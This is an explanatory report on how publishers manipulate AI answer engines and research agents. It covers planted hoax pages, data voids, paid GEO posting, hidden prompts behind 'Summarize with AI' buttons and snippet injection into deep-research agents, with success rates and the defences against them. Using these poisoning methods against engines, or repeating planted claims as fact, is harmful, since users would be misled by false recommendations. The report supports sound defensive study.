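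If three reviewers had measured the noise separately, each with the same 90% reliability, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time. Disagreement among them would also warn the user of a possible error. Ten copies of one review never disagree, so when the reviewer makes a mistake, the user sees ten sources confirming it. A manufacturer that wanted a better figure would need to influence only that reviewer.

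Most sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for sources with normally distributed errors of equal size. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, then k sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten pages are worth 3.6 independent sources when ρ is 0.2, 1.8 when it is 0.5, and just one when it is 1.

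Language models often fail to discount repeated versions of the same story. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models news reports containing false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. Phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant increase. It accepted none of the claims when a note explained that the reports were reprints of one story, but all of them when the three reports used different wording. When a note explained that the differently worded reports were rewrites of the same story, it still accepted 36%. These models are all well behind current ones.

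In medicine, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much credit to several papers from one clinical trial, even when they could recognize the connection. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), though, most models showed some sensitivity to dependence between sources.

Telling a model to count each source only once can make its judgement worse. Shao and colleagues gave newer models groups of reports with known reliability, which let the researchers calculate the correct probabilities. When the reports in a group shared a source label but had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the count-once rule in all 744 cases, and their estimates moved further from the correct ones because the rule discarded real evidence. An engine therefore needs to know how closely its sources depend on one another, and rewriting makes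 this harder to detect. Metales and colleagues found that a text-similarity detector linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of 600 versions reworded by three language models.

Copying was common before publishers had language models. In a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, the same detector found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Language models make copied text easy to rewrite, which adds to the problem and removes the matching text that used to reveal it.

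### From closed pools to the live web

In a closed pool, the researchers set the number of machine-written pages. Yu and colleagues added 20 per question and no new human-written ones, and Druck and Smith also added only the model's own articles. On the live web, people keep publishing original work, at a rate that depends partly on whether it still pays. The experiments can therefore show how an engine responds to a given mixture of pages, but not what mixture the web will reach.

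The rankers in Yu and colleagues' experiment also scored pages mainly by their text. A live engine can use a site's links and history, so 20 articles from a new content farm might never get near the top ten. Live engines also have far more pages to choose from. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that less than half of the links in AI Overviews overlapped with the top ten ordinary results, and less than 60% with the top 100.

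This wider reach may protect variety as a pool of 30 pages can't, but it may also bring in more machine-written sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of live engines, found several websites whose cited pages all appeared to be machine-written. Pages on 30 different websites could also still come from one review. Counting independent sources on the live web would require tracing where each page got its facts. The researchers could mostly skip this step in the pool experiments because they had made the added pages themselves.

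## What is observed in deployed answer engines

Researchers and journalists have tested live answer engines by publishing false claims and checking whether the engines repeat them. Others have counted manipulated pages or graded the engines' answers to ordinary questions.

### Hoaxes that reached the answers

In February 2026, a BBC journalist published a blog post claiming to be a world-champion hot-dog eater. *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* (Myle) reports that Google's AI search features repeated the claim within 24 hours. A reader's summary on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* adds that ChatGPT and Gemini repeated it when asked for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. The search consultant Lily Ray invented an update to Google's ranking system and described it in a handful of machine-written posts. Bernstein (2026) reports that AI Overviews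 and Perplexity presented the update as fact within a day.

Hardly anyone had written about either subject before, so the engines had few other sources to draw on. Researchers call such a gap a data void, and it can be very narrow. In June 2026, Reddit users spread a story that Vice President Vance had bitten President Trump and given him rabies. Few people get more press coverage than Trump, but reliable outlets had no reason to deny that he had rabies. *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026) describes how fake posts, screenshots and a mock website helped the story get past AI search engines. DuckDuckGo's AI reported that Trump had died, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

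False claims from chatbots or fake papers can also end up in work that engines may read later. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg explains how she invented a disease called bixonimania. Her fake papers contained obvious jokes, but chatbots treated the disease as real, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that some scientists cited the papers.

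The search-software company Ahrefs tested how answer engines handle conflicting sources by building a website for a made-up brand and planting contradictory stories about it elsewhere. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that Gemini, Grok, AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot all relied on a fake investigation on Medium over the brand's own FAQ. Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* disputes the company's interpretation. The dispute is reasonable because the brand didn't exist, so its official site was no truer than the Medium article. The test still shows that engines may rely on a detailed story over an official denial, which is a risk for a small company with a hostile rival.

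AI answers can also mislead people outside of tests. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes investigating a supposed multinational oil storage company whose phone numbers matched those of a Houston baklava caterer. A real firm had put up a fictional website, and Google's AI answers helped convince Elliott for a while that the reporting had missed something major.

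Each of these cases shows that a live engine can repeat a falsehood. But the cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, because journalists usually don't publish a story when their fake post has no effect.

### One topic that worked and two that mostly failed

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports failures as well as successes. The Search Engine Journal headline *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026) describes the paper's most successful topic.

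The team, mostly from Fudan University in Shanghai, first put 120 questions to ten engines to learn which websites each one cites. Six of the engines were Chinese, and the other four were ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. On average, ordinary users could publish on about 13 of the 20 websites that an engine cited most. The researchers picked nine publishing platforms from these lists, including YouTube, Medium and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They posted one article on each platform about each of three topics:

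- an invented engineering method, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", with a made-up figure for how well it protects fuel tanks in microgravity
- the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers, with an invented statistic
- an invented ergonomic keyboard, with made-up test results.

They then asked the engines about these topics every day for a week. Of 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated one of its invented details. The last two columns of the table below count only answers from engines that had already cited an article on the topic, so they overstate what a typical user would have seen that week.

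| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering method | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

All four non-Chinese engines cited the engineering method. Only Perplexity cited the articles about programmers, in 4 of 35 answers, and it never repeated the invented statistic. None of the four cited the keyboard. Seven of the nine publishing platforms were Chinese, which gave these engines less to find, but the same platforms had been enough to get the engineering method cited.

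Of the three topics, the keyboard is the closest to what a shop would attempt. Nobody had written about it before, but the planted articles still had competition, because questions about which keyboard to buy also bring in pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues warn that the topics differed in several ways, so they don't attribute the weaker results to competition alone.

A repeat of the test used ten more inventions, with three posts for each. At least one engine cited the posts for nine of them. Overall, 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated its details. An invented photography project had the highest citation rate, at 58.1%. None of the 210 answers about an aroma storage box cited its posts, and the next lowest rates were for a smart door latch and a toy, at about 23% each. The three consumer goods therefore had the lowest rates, which fits the result for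 the keyboard, although ten topics are too few to establish a pattern.

The choice of website mattered more than the number of articles. In five further tests, Liu and colleagues published matching articles on a site that engines often cited and on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always surfaced sooner. The best of the rarely or never cited sites needed 20 articles before an engine cited one, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog got no citation within a week. A publisher therefore has good reason to fill other people's websites with promotional posts instead of improving its own.

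The researchers deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day, but the Chinese engine Doubao still cited the invented engineering method on each of the next four days.

### A single page in an empty topic

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tested how much a single page can influence answer engines. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues created 56 data voids and published one page for each, using newly coined terms, outdated terms or loaded phrasings that reliable pages don't address. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these terms and phrasings in neutral, excited and skeptical tones.

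The planted page affected the answer or appeared among its sources in 31% of cases. The rate was 42.3% for pages on established websites or on new ones that the researchers had submitted to search engines by hand, so pages on new websites left for search engines to find had a lower rate. Phrasing the question skeptically helped only slightly. Only 26.8% of answers that cited or used the planted content included a warning.

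These users asked about the exact term or framing the attacker had prepared. Guerra and colleagues assume that someone, perhaps in an online parents' group, has already prompted them to search for it. Someone who asks which supplements are safe for children is much harder to reach than someone who asks about a supplement the attacker has named. For shops, this makes queries about invented technologies and brand names more promising targets than queries like "best projector".

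### When the false page is certain to be read

In June 2026, the security company Lasso published a study of what it called GEO poisoning. Lasso's researchers built an ordinary-looking health website with an article recommending colloidal silver, a treatment with no scientific backing. They added statistics, authoritative language and expert-style references, but no hidden instructions.

Lasso researcher Eliya Saban explains in CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) that the team gave five models the false article along with ten legitimate search results. Another model then judged whether each answer promoted the treatment. Four of the five models failed against at least one technique. The best single technique succeeded in 92% of runs against one model, and a combination of two succeeded in 98%.

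Those percentages are the highest from 17 techniques and five combinations across five models. The models also received the same pages each time, which removed the chance that a search engine would ignore the false site. Colloidal silver is well documented, and the model had ten legitimate sources, so a false page that reaches the model doesn't always need a data void to influence the answer. Some answers promoted the treatment without citing the website, which left users no obvious way to trace the claim.

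Getting that far with traditional search spam is difficult. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes another Fudan study, by Pei Chen and colleagues (2026), which found that AI search engines filter out 99.78% of such attacks. Tactics designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers, though the doubled rate may still be low. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by posting on websites that the engines already cited.

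Other teams keep false content off the live web for ethical reasons. Cornell researchers, for example, altered Reddit comments only inside a simulation, according to 404 Media.

### Firms that already manipulate

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team found ordinary companies trying to influence AI assistants. According to Saban, the team documented about 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies, several of them in health and finance. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which are links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Each prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to recommend the company as a trusted source.

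Unlike an instruction hidden in a web page, this command reaches the assistant as part of the user's own request, so a model that has learned to ignore commands in web pages may still follow it. Microsoft's count shows that real businesses do this, but it is a minimum because the team may have missed similar buttons. It also doesn't measure how often the prompts changed a recommendation.

Firms can buy a similar service cheaply. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers that advertised GEO or closely related marketing. Starting prices for English-language services ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. They paid one Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five websites, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. The accounts behind the posts had previously promoted unrelated businesses,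 which suggests that the vendor had other paying customers. One purchase isn't enough to estimate how often such campaigns succeed, but it shows that the necessary accounts and procedures already exist. A Chinese television exposé showed the same about a month after Microsoft's report.

### How many pages publishers have optimized

*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common GEO is by training a detector on pages with and without known GEO changes. The detector flagged 898 (8.9%) of the 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini's search had retrieved for 1,000 real queries. The rate was 8.1% for Google's ordinary results and 9.1% for Gemini's.

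Among pages with a last-updated date, the detector flagged 7.0% of those from 2024, 12.8% from 2025 and 16.4% from 2026. These pages all came from one set of search results, so the increase may not reflect growth in GEO. Publishers that practise GEO probably update their pages more often, so their pages would cluster in the latest year even if GEO were no more common than before.

The detector also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of ordinary pages, more than half of the 898 flags would be false alarms. In tests on pages without GEO, its false-alarm rates for machine-written and human-written text differed by about 11 percentage points. If it flagged machine-written pages more often, as seems likely, the spread of AI writing could explain part of the apparent growth in GEO.

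Optimized pages can be honest, so Chu and colleagues also examined the sources cited by the flagged pages. They rated 69.3% of these citations as hard to verify, because the cited site had little editorial accountability or readers couldn't easily inspect it. They didn't check the citations on unflagged pages, so GEO pages may cite no worse sources than other pages do.

### The growth of content farms

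DoubleVerify, a company that checks where online ads appear, tracks websites filled with low-quality AI-generated text. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that monthly ad requests to such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. A page with ad space normally sends an ad request when it loads, so the number of requests roughly measures visits.

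The number of these content farms in the second quarter was more than five times what it had been a year earlier, while traffic to them quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by at least a fifth, as one would expect if the sites were increasingly competing for the same visitors.

Flynn and Fischer connect the growth to competition over what chatbots recommend, but the published numbers don't separate visitors who came from answer engines from those who came through ordinary search or social media. Answer engines may not be the main cause, since content farms earn their money from advertising and citations bring few clicks. The data is good evidence that publishers are producing much more low-quality material and still earning money from it. It doesn't show how much of that material reaches answers, although the *Synthetic Sources?* audit suggests that some machine-written pages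 do.

### What audits find in the answers

The best-known audit of citations, published in 2023 by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, is older than the term GEO. It checked answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. According to Martinez's summary, the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The engines have changed a great deal since then. But unsupported claims were common before publishers had an established way to optimize for answer engines, so finding them today is not by itself a sign of manipulation.

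More recent figures suggest that an answer can be right even when its sources are poor. Bernstein cites New York Times research that found 91% of AI Overviews accurate, but 56% of the accurate ones cited sources that were bad, irrelevant or didn't support the answer. Only about 40% of all the overviews were therefore both accurate and well sourced. A user who checked the links would often be unable to tell a correct answer from a planted one. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and judged all of them bad at citing news.

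Answer engines also choose different sources than ordinary search does. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than Google's ordinary results to use websites that are popular or run by governments or educational institutions. AI Overviews appeared for 93.8% of the political queries they tested. For sensitive queries, a third of the overviews took a side, and the AI systems relied on less credible sources than ordinary search did. Less reliance on established websites gives small publishers, including those that manipulate the engines, a better chance of being used as sources.

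Part of this difference may come from honest publishers' decisions. Websites that blocked Google's AI crawler were less likely to appear in AI Overviews, even though Google could still use their content. Grossman and colleagues note that reputable publishers often restrict such crawlers. If they do so to protect their work, other sites become more likely to appear in answers, and the answers can get worse even if manipulation doesn't increase.

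### Different engines, different runs

Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews shared few sources with Google's ordinary results or with Gemini for the same question, even though Google runs all three systems. They measured overlap by dividing the number of sources two lists share by the number of distinct sources across both, so identical lists score 1. AI Overviews averaged 0.18 with Google's ordinary results and 0.11 with Gemini. Each list had about nine sources, so these averages correspond to roughly three and two shared sources. The overlap was lower for shopping keywords, at 0.06 to 0.08.

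Liu and colleagues also found that engines from different companies cite largely different websites. When they compared the 20 websites that each of their ten engines cited most, the average overlap was 0.20. Chinese engines also favoured their owners' platforms. Baidu's Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from websites that Baidu owned, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from the other engines. A manipulator that succeeds on one engine may therefore not appear on another. This gives some protection to users who compare several engines, and it means that a firm that wants to appear on all of them has to run several campaigns.

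The same engine also changes its sources from one run to the next. Schulte and colleagues (2026), in a study that Martinez reviews, followed four engines for 45 days and found that the sources for a repeated question had an average overlap of only about 0.34 to 0.42. At that level, two lists of ten sources have five or six in common. Repeating the question within 24 hours gave similar numbers, so most of the variation is probably random rather than a gradual change in the web. Schulte and colleagues suggest asking each question seven or eight times.

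This variation makes both success and failure easy to misread. A shop missing from one answer may appear in the next without having changed anything, and if it rewrote its page in between, it may wrongly credit the rewrite. Field test results also need to be read with this variation in mind. Liu and colleagues report that eight engines cited their invented method, meaning that each did so at least once in a week of daily questions. In the 20 answers ChatGPT gave after first citing the method, it cited the method in only 7 and repeated its details in 2.

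### Whether GEO brings visitors

The planted-page studies count citations and repeated claims, which are worth money only if they lead to visits or sales. In the studies Martinez reviewed, no GEO technique had a causal effect that was stable across platforms and over time, either on whether engines find a page or on what users do afterwards. The most direct evidence of extra traffic still comes from the website described earlier, whose optimized pages gained more visits from ChatGPT than its other pages, but chance could explain that difference.

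AI answers to questions about the marketing agency Seer Interactive kept mentioning high turnover among its account managers. The phrase appeared 67 times in the answers the agency collected. Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* traced it to one review from 2018 that several directories had copied, and the copies passed for independent confirmation.

Seer published its own figure, a staff retention rate of 79.2%. Perplexity cited it the same day, and the old claim stopped appearing after two citations. By February the citations to the new page had also stopped, because Perplexity had changed its sources. Seer had no comparison page and was reporting on its own work, so the timing is only suggestive evidence that the new page had an effect. It also did not measure visits. If such gains usually fade this quickly, publishers would have to keep redoing the work, which would make mutual optimization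 more wasteful than the low cost of a single rewrite suggests.

GEO may sometimes pay despite the lack of good evidence, since some sales may follow without a click. A convincing test would involve optimizing a random selection from many similar pages and tracking visits and sales for all of them for months. Large retailers could run one easily, but they have little reason to publish a result that would help their competitors.

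### The missing record of answer quality

Nobody has published a study that tests live engines on the same questions year after year, grades the answers, and records how many of the retrieved pages are manipulated. Without one, nobody can say whether GEO has made deployed engines better or worse overall.

A few existing measurements come close to capturing parts of collective degradation. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) tracks how long Google AI Overviews in a preregistered panel keep the same sources, which measures stability, not accuracy. DoubleVerify's figures cover nine months of activity on content farms, not the answers that users receive. Myle reports that AI chatbots now repeat false information 35% of the time, up from 18%. But that comparison has only two data points, and the rise could be due entirely to chatbots answering questions they used to decline.

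Even a long series of grades would be hard to interpret, because companies keep replacing the models behind their engines. Accuracy could rise while the available pages got worse, if newer models were better at ignoring bad sources. It could also fall because a company switched to a cheaper model. Researchers could separate these causes by saving a set of pages now. In later years, they could give the same model the saved pages and newly retrieved ones for the same questions. If the model did increasingly badly with the new pages on questions whose answers hadn't changed, the decline would have to come from the web or from the way the engine searched it. Researchers would still need to find out how much of the decline was due to manipulation and how much to publishers that had stopped producing original work.

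## What platforms can do: rules, detection and robust design

Companies that run answer engines can punish publishers for manipulation and design the engines so that publishers gain less from it. Google and Microsoft now have written rules against manipulation. These rules are easiest to enforce against tricks that software can recognize on a page, such as hidden text, and hardest to enforce against a plausible falsehood on somebody else's website.

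### What Google and Microsoft prohibit

Google used to define spam as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate its search systems "in order to rank highly". An AI answer has no ranking in that sense, so it was unclear whether the definition covered it. On 15 May 2026, Google widened the definition to techniques for getting content featured prominently, including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land (2026), the change added no new rules but confirmed that the existing ones apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that Google says it was already enforcing them on both.

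The rule covers attempts, so a shop can break it even if its trick fails. In Hu's model, a defence that only makes attacks less reliable can make them more tempting, which is a reason to penalise attempts.

Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from Google's results. Automated systems look for violations, and Google's staff sometimes review a site and impose a penalty called a manual action. A page that drops out of Google's index can't appear in AI Overviews either.

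Google's list of prohibited practices covers most hidden instructions. White text on a white background, text positioned off the screen and text with a font size of zero count as hidden text. Tabs that open on a click and text meant for screen readers are allowed. The list also covers content farms that produce many pages of little value to users, whether people or machines write them. It applies less clearly to an invented statistic in plain view. Google could treat the statistic as an attempt to deceive users, but it would first have to find out that it is false.

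Another rule covers pages that a third party places on a well-known website mainly to exploit that site's ranking. If a shop paid a medical site to host a page about the best projectors, Google might take manual action against the page, but only in results shown outside the European Economic Area. Within the area, Google may instead rank such pages separately from the rest of the site.

Google also prohibits paying for links to improve a ranking. But an answer engine can pick up a brand mention without a link, and a software platform has begun to automate buying such mentions. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Gary Illyes of Google, speaking at an event in Sydney in May, strongly warned against buying them.

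An earlier version of Microsoft's Bing guidelines had a short rule under which Bing could demote or delist a site for prompt injection, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. In February 2026, Microsoft expanded this into a full section on "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation", according to Search Engine Journal. It also extended its keyword stuffing rule to "artificially engineered language", meaning text designed to trigger citations or AI responses. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* reports that a site that breaks the guidelines can become less eligible as a source for AI answers.

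In the same guidelines, Microsoft accepts GEO by name and advises publishers to state facts directly and put essential information near the top of the page. A shop that moves its projector's picture width to the first paragraph to win a citation is following this advice. It may be breaking the rules if it engineers its wording for the same purpose, and Microsoft has to decide where the boundary is between the two.

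Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also deployed protections in Copilot against the prompts that companies hid behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, but it gives no success rate. These prompts are meant to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source, so their effect could outlast the conversation.

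Google's and Microsoft's penalties don't apply to ChatGPT or Perplexity, though they may affect other engines that draw on the same search results. Lily Ray, the consultant who planted the story about a Google update, expects sites that lose visibility in Google to lose it in ChatGPT too, according to Search Engine Land.

### Enforcement so far

Google had released four spam updates in 2026 by early October, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). These updates change the automated systems that detect violations. The June update came about a month after the new wording, and the August update applied worldwide and in all languages. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes reports that the August update mainly caught mass-produced AI pages. Each update covers several kinds of spam,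 so the updates don't show how many sites Google has penalized for manipulating AI answers.

One common tactic is for a company to publish a list of the best products and put its own first. Ray ran 100 queries about business software and looked at the Google AI answers that cited such lists. 83% of those answers did not recommend the company that had written the list. Ray also found that citations of these lists in AI Overviews had fallen by 38%. Ray sells help to companies that Google has penalized, and so benefits from strict enforcement. There is also no earlier figure to compare with the 83%, which may partly reflect a language model's ordinary caution about self-praise.

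If the figure is roughly right, though, many of these companies have published lists that promote their competitors. An engine can ignore the author's own entry and use the rest of the list, without having to assess the product's quality. A company can avoid this by paying someone else to publish the list, which may be why there is now a market for brand mentions.

### When the manipulated page belongs to someone else

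A publisher that posts on Reddit has no site of its own for Google to penalize. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech measured how much one such post could affect deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and then write a long report. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o mini, a model much less capable than current ones.

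Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where anyone can contribute. The agents also retrieved the same pages repeatedly, and one retrieved a single product-comparison video for 11 differently worded questions. An attacker therefore only needs to find a page that turns up repeatedly, without having to guess the user's question or the agent's searches.

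For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-contributed page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever the agent retrieved that page again, their software added about 13 words to the search snippet, promoting something that doesn't exist, without changing anything on the live web. For example, it added a sentence recommending Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, to the snippet for a Reddit thread about food in Austin.

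| | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the altered snippet reached the agent | 76.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| Reports that named the invented product or business, all runs | 37.1% | 30.7% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named it, only runs in which the snippet reached the agent | 48.6% | 50.6% | 37.8% |

The 38–51% range in the paper's abstract comes from the last row. Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22–37% of the time. These rates may still overstate how often an outside attacker would succeed, because the researchers picked their targets from the agents' own search records.

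Longer pages gave only partial protection. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, three of which ended with about 130 promotional words, they named the invented item in 30–53% of the runs in which they received an altered thread. The topic made more difference than page length. Agents that received the altered snippet named a fake roadside-assistance company in their reports at least 45% of the time, but a fake cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. For weight-loss supplements, the pages chosen for alteration never came up.

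After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements changed how they moderate posts and said people were already trying such attacks there. Zhang and colleagues then tested one agent on 460 supplement questions, and it named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

Google can penalize a site for spam that its visitors post, but the penalty falls on the host and on everyone else who wrote there. An engine could instead ignore sites open to public contributions. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, one agent's average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and it didn't search for replacements. A language model's score for the agent's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still conclude that blocking lowers quality, and argue that the score misses the value of first-hand experience.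 They may be right, but their data doesn't show a large loss of quality.

Blocking would probably do more harm to live engines, since many of the sites they cite most let ordinary users post. Liu and colleagues recommend checking where a cited page came from, how it was published and how soon the engine cited it. An engine could give less weight to a day-old post from an account that has promoted several unrelated businesses. A post's age alone is a poor test, because honest reports of breaking news are also new.

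### Teaching models to treat pages as data

Platforms can defend against hidden instructions by marking the operator's commands and publishers' text differently, and training the model to follow only the operator. During training, developers give the model pages that contain commands and reward it for answering the original question as if the commands were ordinary text. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* describes three versions: training models to distinguish instructions from data, adding special markers to the input, and teaching models to rank instructions by who gave them. Nestaas and colleagues couldn't test any of these defenses on the commercial engines they attacked, and noted that few researchers had tried them against attackers who adapt to them.

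Newer models do seem to have learned not to follow instructions in web pages. In the 13-model test by Chen, Ren and colleagues, hidden instructions almost never worked. Planted sources that cited one another worked much better, because they contained no instructions for the model to refuse. A model that correctly treats a claim such as "Sleep researchers rate it the quietest on sale" as data may still accept it as true. Making models ignore all claims on web pages would solve this problem, but then they couldn't use those pages to answer questions.

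### Filtering pages and answers

An engine can also try to remove manipulated text before the model reads it. A simple filter can catch illegible text and obvious phrases such as "new instructions". Another common filter flags text that is hard for a language model to predict, because some automated attacks produce strings of near-gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues tested the second kind on 300 altered snippets and 300 ordinary ones of the same length. The altered snippets were easier to predict, because a language model had written the added words and real people on Reddit write less smoothly. The filter would therefore tend to remove honest comments and keep the advertising. Reversing it to flag fluent text helps only a little, and would also penalize people who write well. Given one altered and one ordinary snippet, the best version would rate the altered one as more suspicious 67.5% of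 the time, where chance would be 50%.

Platforms can use a language model to check each snippet more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking every retrieved page would add 33–61% to the agents' model calls. Checking only user-contributed pages would add 7–11%. They didn't measure how many attacks these checks would catch. A smaller, purpose-built detector would need less computation, but it would have to be trained on labelled examples of manipulated posts, and attackers would then change their methods.

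Checking the finished answer works no better, because a successful attack changes little of it. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, manipulated reports from the three agents scored between 0.86 and 0.89 against clean reports on the same question. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored between 0.72 and 0.80 against one another. This comparison makes the attack look rather harder to detect than it is, since answers to different questions should differ. Even so, a live engine would find detection harder than the researchers did, because it has no clean version of the answer to compare with.

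Rewritten pages can be harder to catch than outright attacks. Martinez reports that in *GEO-Bench*, at least one of two simple detectors flagged adversarial attacks in most settings, but some ordinary rewrites escaped both. Honest rewrites should not be flagged, but neither detector checks facts, so rewrites containing invented facts could escape too.

### Limiting what one page can do

An engine that can't tell which pages are manipulated can still limit each page's influence. Nestaas and colleagues describe a method that splits the retrieved text into parts, has a language model answer from each part separately, and combines the answers by something like a vote. A manipulated page can then corrupt only the answer from its own part.

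Suppose an engine reads ten pages separately to find a projector's noise level, gets 28 decibels from seven and 35 from three, and uses the most common answer. If an attacker changes one of the seven pages to 35, the vote becomes six to four and the answer stays the same. Changing a second page produces a tie. Each changed page reduces the lead by at most two votes, so an attacker has to change at least half as many pages as there are votes in the lead. This guarantee is stronger than anything a filter offers because it holds however persuasive the text is.

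The method suits questions with one correct answer, but Nestaas and colleagues doubt that it can help an engine choose among competing products. If ten shops each have one page recommending their own projector, every projector gets one vote, and a shop that adds a second page wins. The engine also can't make the comparison the shopper asked for while reading each page in isolation. It could instead collect the price and noise level from each page and compare them afterwards, but each shop may be the only source for its own figures, so there would be no competing answers to vote on.

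Even for facts, a vote across pages is only as reliable as the pages are independent. The vendor that Liu and colleagues hired published 13 posts, enough to outvote ten genuine pages.

The Cornell experiment offers some evidence that a milder limit helps. Of the three agents tested, OmniThink named the invented items least often, and it passes only the three most relevant passages to each section of its report. Co-STORM accepted every altered snippet into its notes. But the agents differ in many other ways, and OmniThink still named the item 38% of the time once it had received an altered snippet.

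### Reranking by agreement

An engine can also compare the retrieved pages with one another before the model reads them. GRADA, a method that Martinez reviews, ranks a page lower if it has little in common with the others, even if it was written to match the question. Martinez reports that GRADA cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with only a small loss of accuracy.

The approach assumes that manipulated pages are in the minority and don't resemble one another. A publisher can undermine this assumption by planting several pages that agree. The approach may also penalize good work. If nine pages repeat the manufacturer's figure of 28 decibels and a reviewer with a sound meter measures 35, the reviewer's page is the outlier. Using agreement as a signal of quality would then discourage the independent testing that engines need and give publishers another reason to copy one another.

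### Showing why the engine chose a source

An engine could show users how much its answer depends on a doubtful claim instead of blocking the claim. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a camera recommended because its page claims to fund world peace. A shopper who saw that reason would probably trust the recommendation less.

They also give reasons for doubt. Nobody has a reliable way to trace a model's choice back to particular text, users won't want to check the reasons for every search, and publishers could study the explanations to learn which text influences the model. Nestaas and colleagues did not test whether explanations change what users believe. Few people would probably read the explanations, since the users Pew studied rarely clicked the links in AI summaries.

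An accurate citation can help the attacker. One agent recommended Sol Azteca and correctly cited the Reddit thread where the added sentence appeared. To a user who saw only the link, the thread would look like a good source of restaurant advice because it belongs to a real community that discusses food in Austin. The engine would do better to show the added sentence and note that the recommendation rested only on one anonymous comment.

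### What mistakes cost

Every filter makes mistakes, and those mistakes hurt some publishers more than others. Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion may penalize small publishers that honestly describe their own products, while lax ones favour those that can produce a lot of content. Suppose twenty honest shops have one page each about projectors and a content farm has 200. A strict filter might penalize the shops for describing what they sell, while a lax one could let the farm's pages outnumber theirs ten to one.

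| Filter | Farm pages it removes | Honest pages it removes by mistake | Farm pages left | Honest pages left | Honest share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 50% | 0% | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | 20 | 19 | 49% |
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 4 | 16 | 80% |

The strict filter gives the engine by far the best pool of pages, but four honest shops lose all their visibility. The content farm loses 196 pages that cost it almost nothing and keeps four. Penalizing the whole site would remove the farm with one decision, unless its owner had spread the pages over many domains. Google's rules also prohibit this, but Google has to discover that the sites have the same owner.

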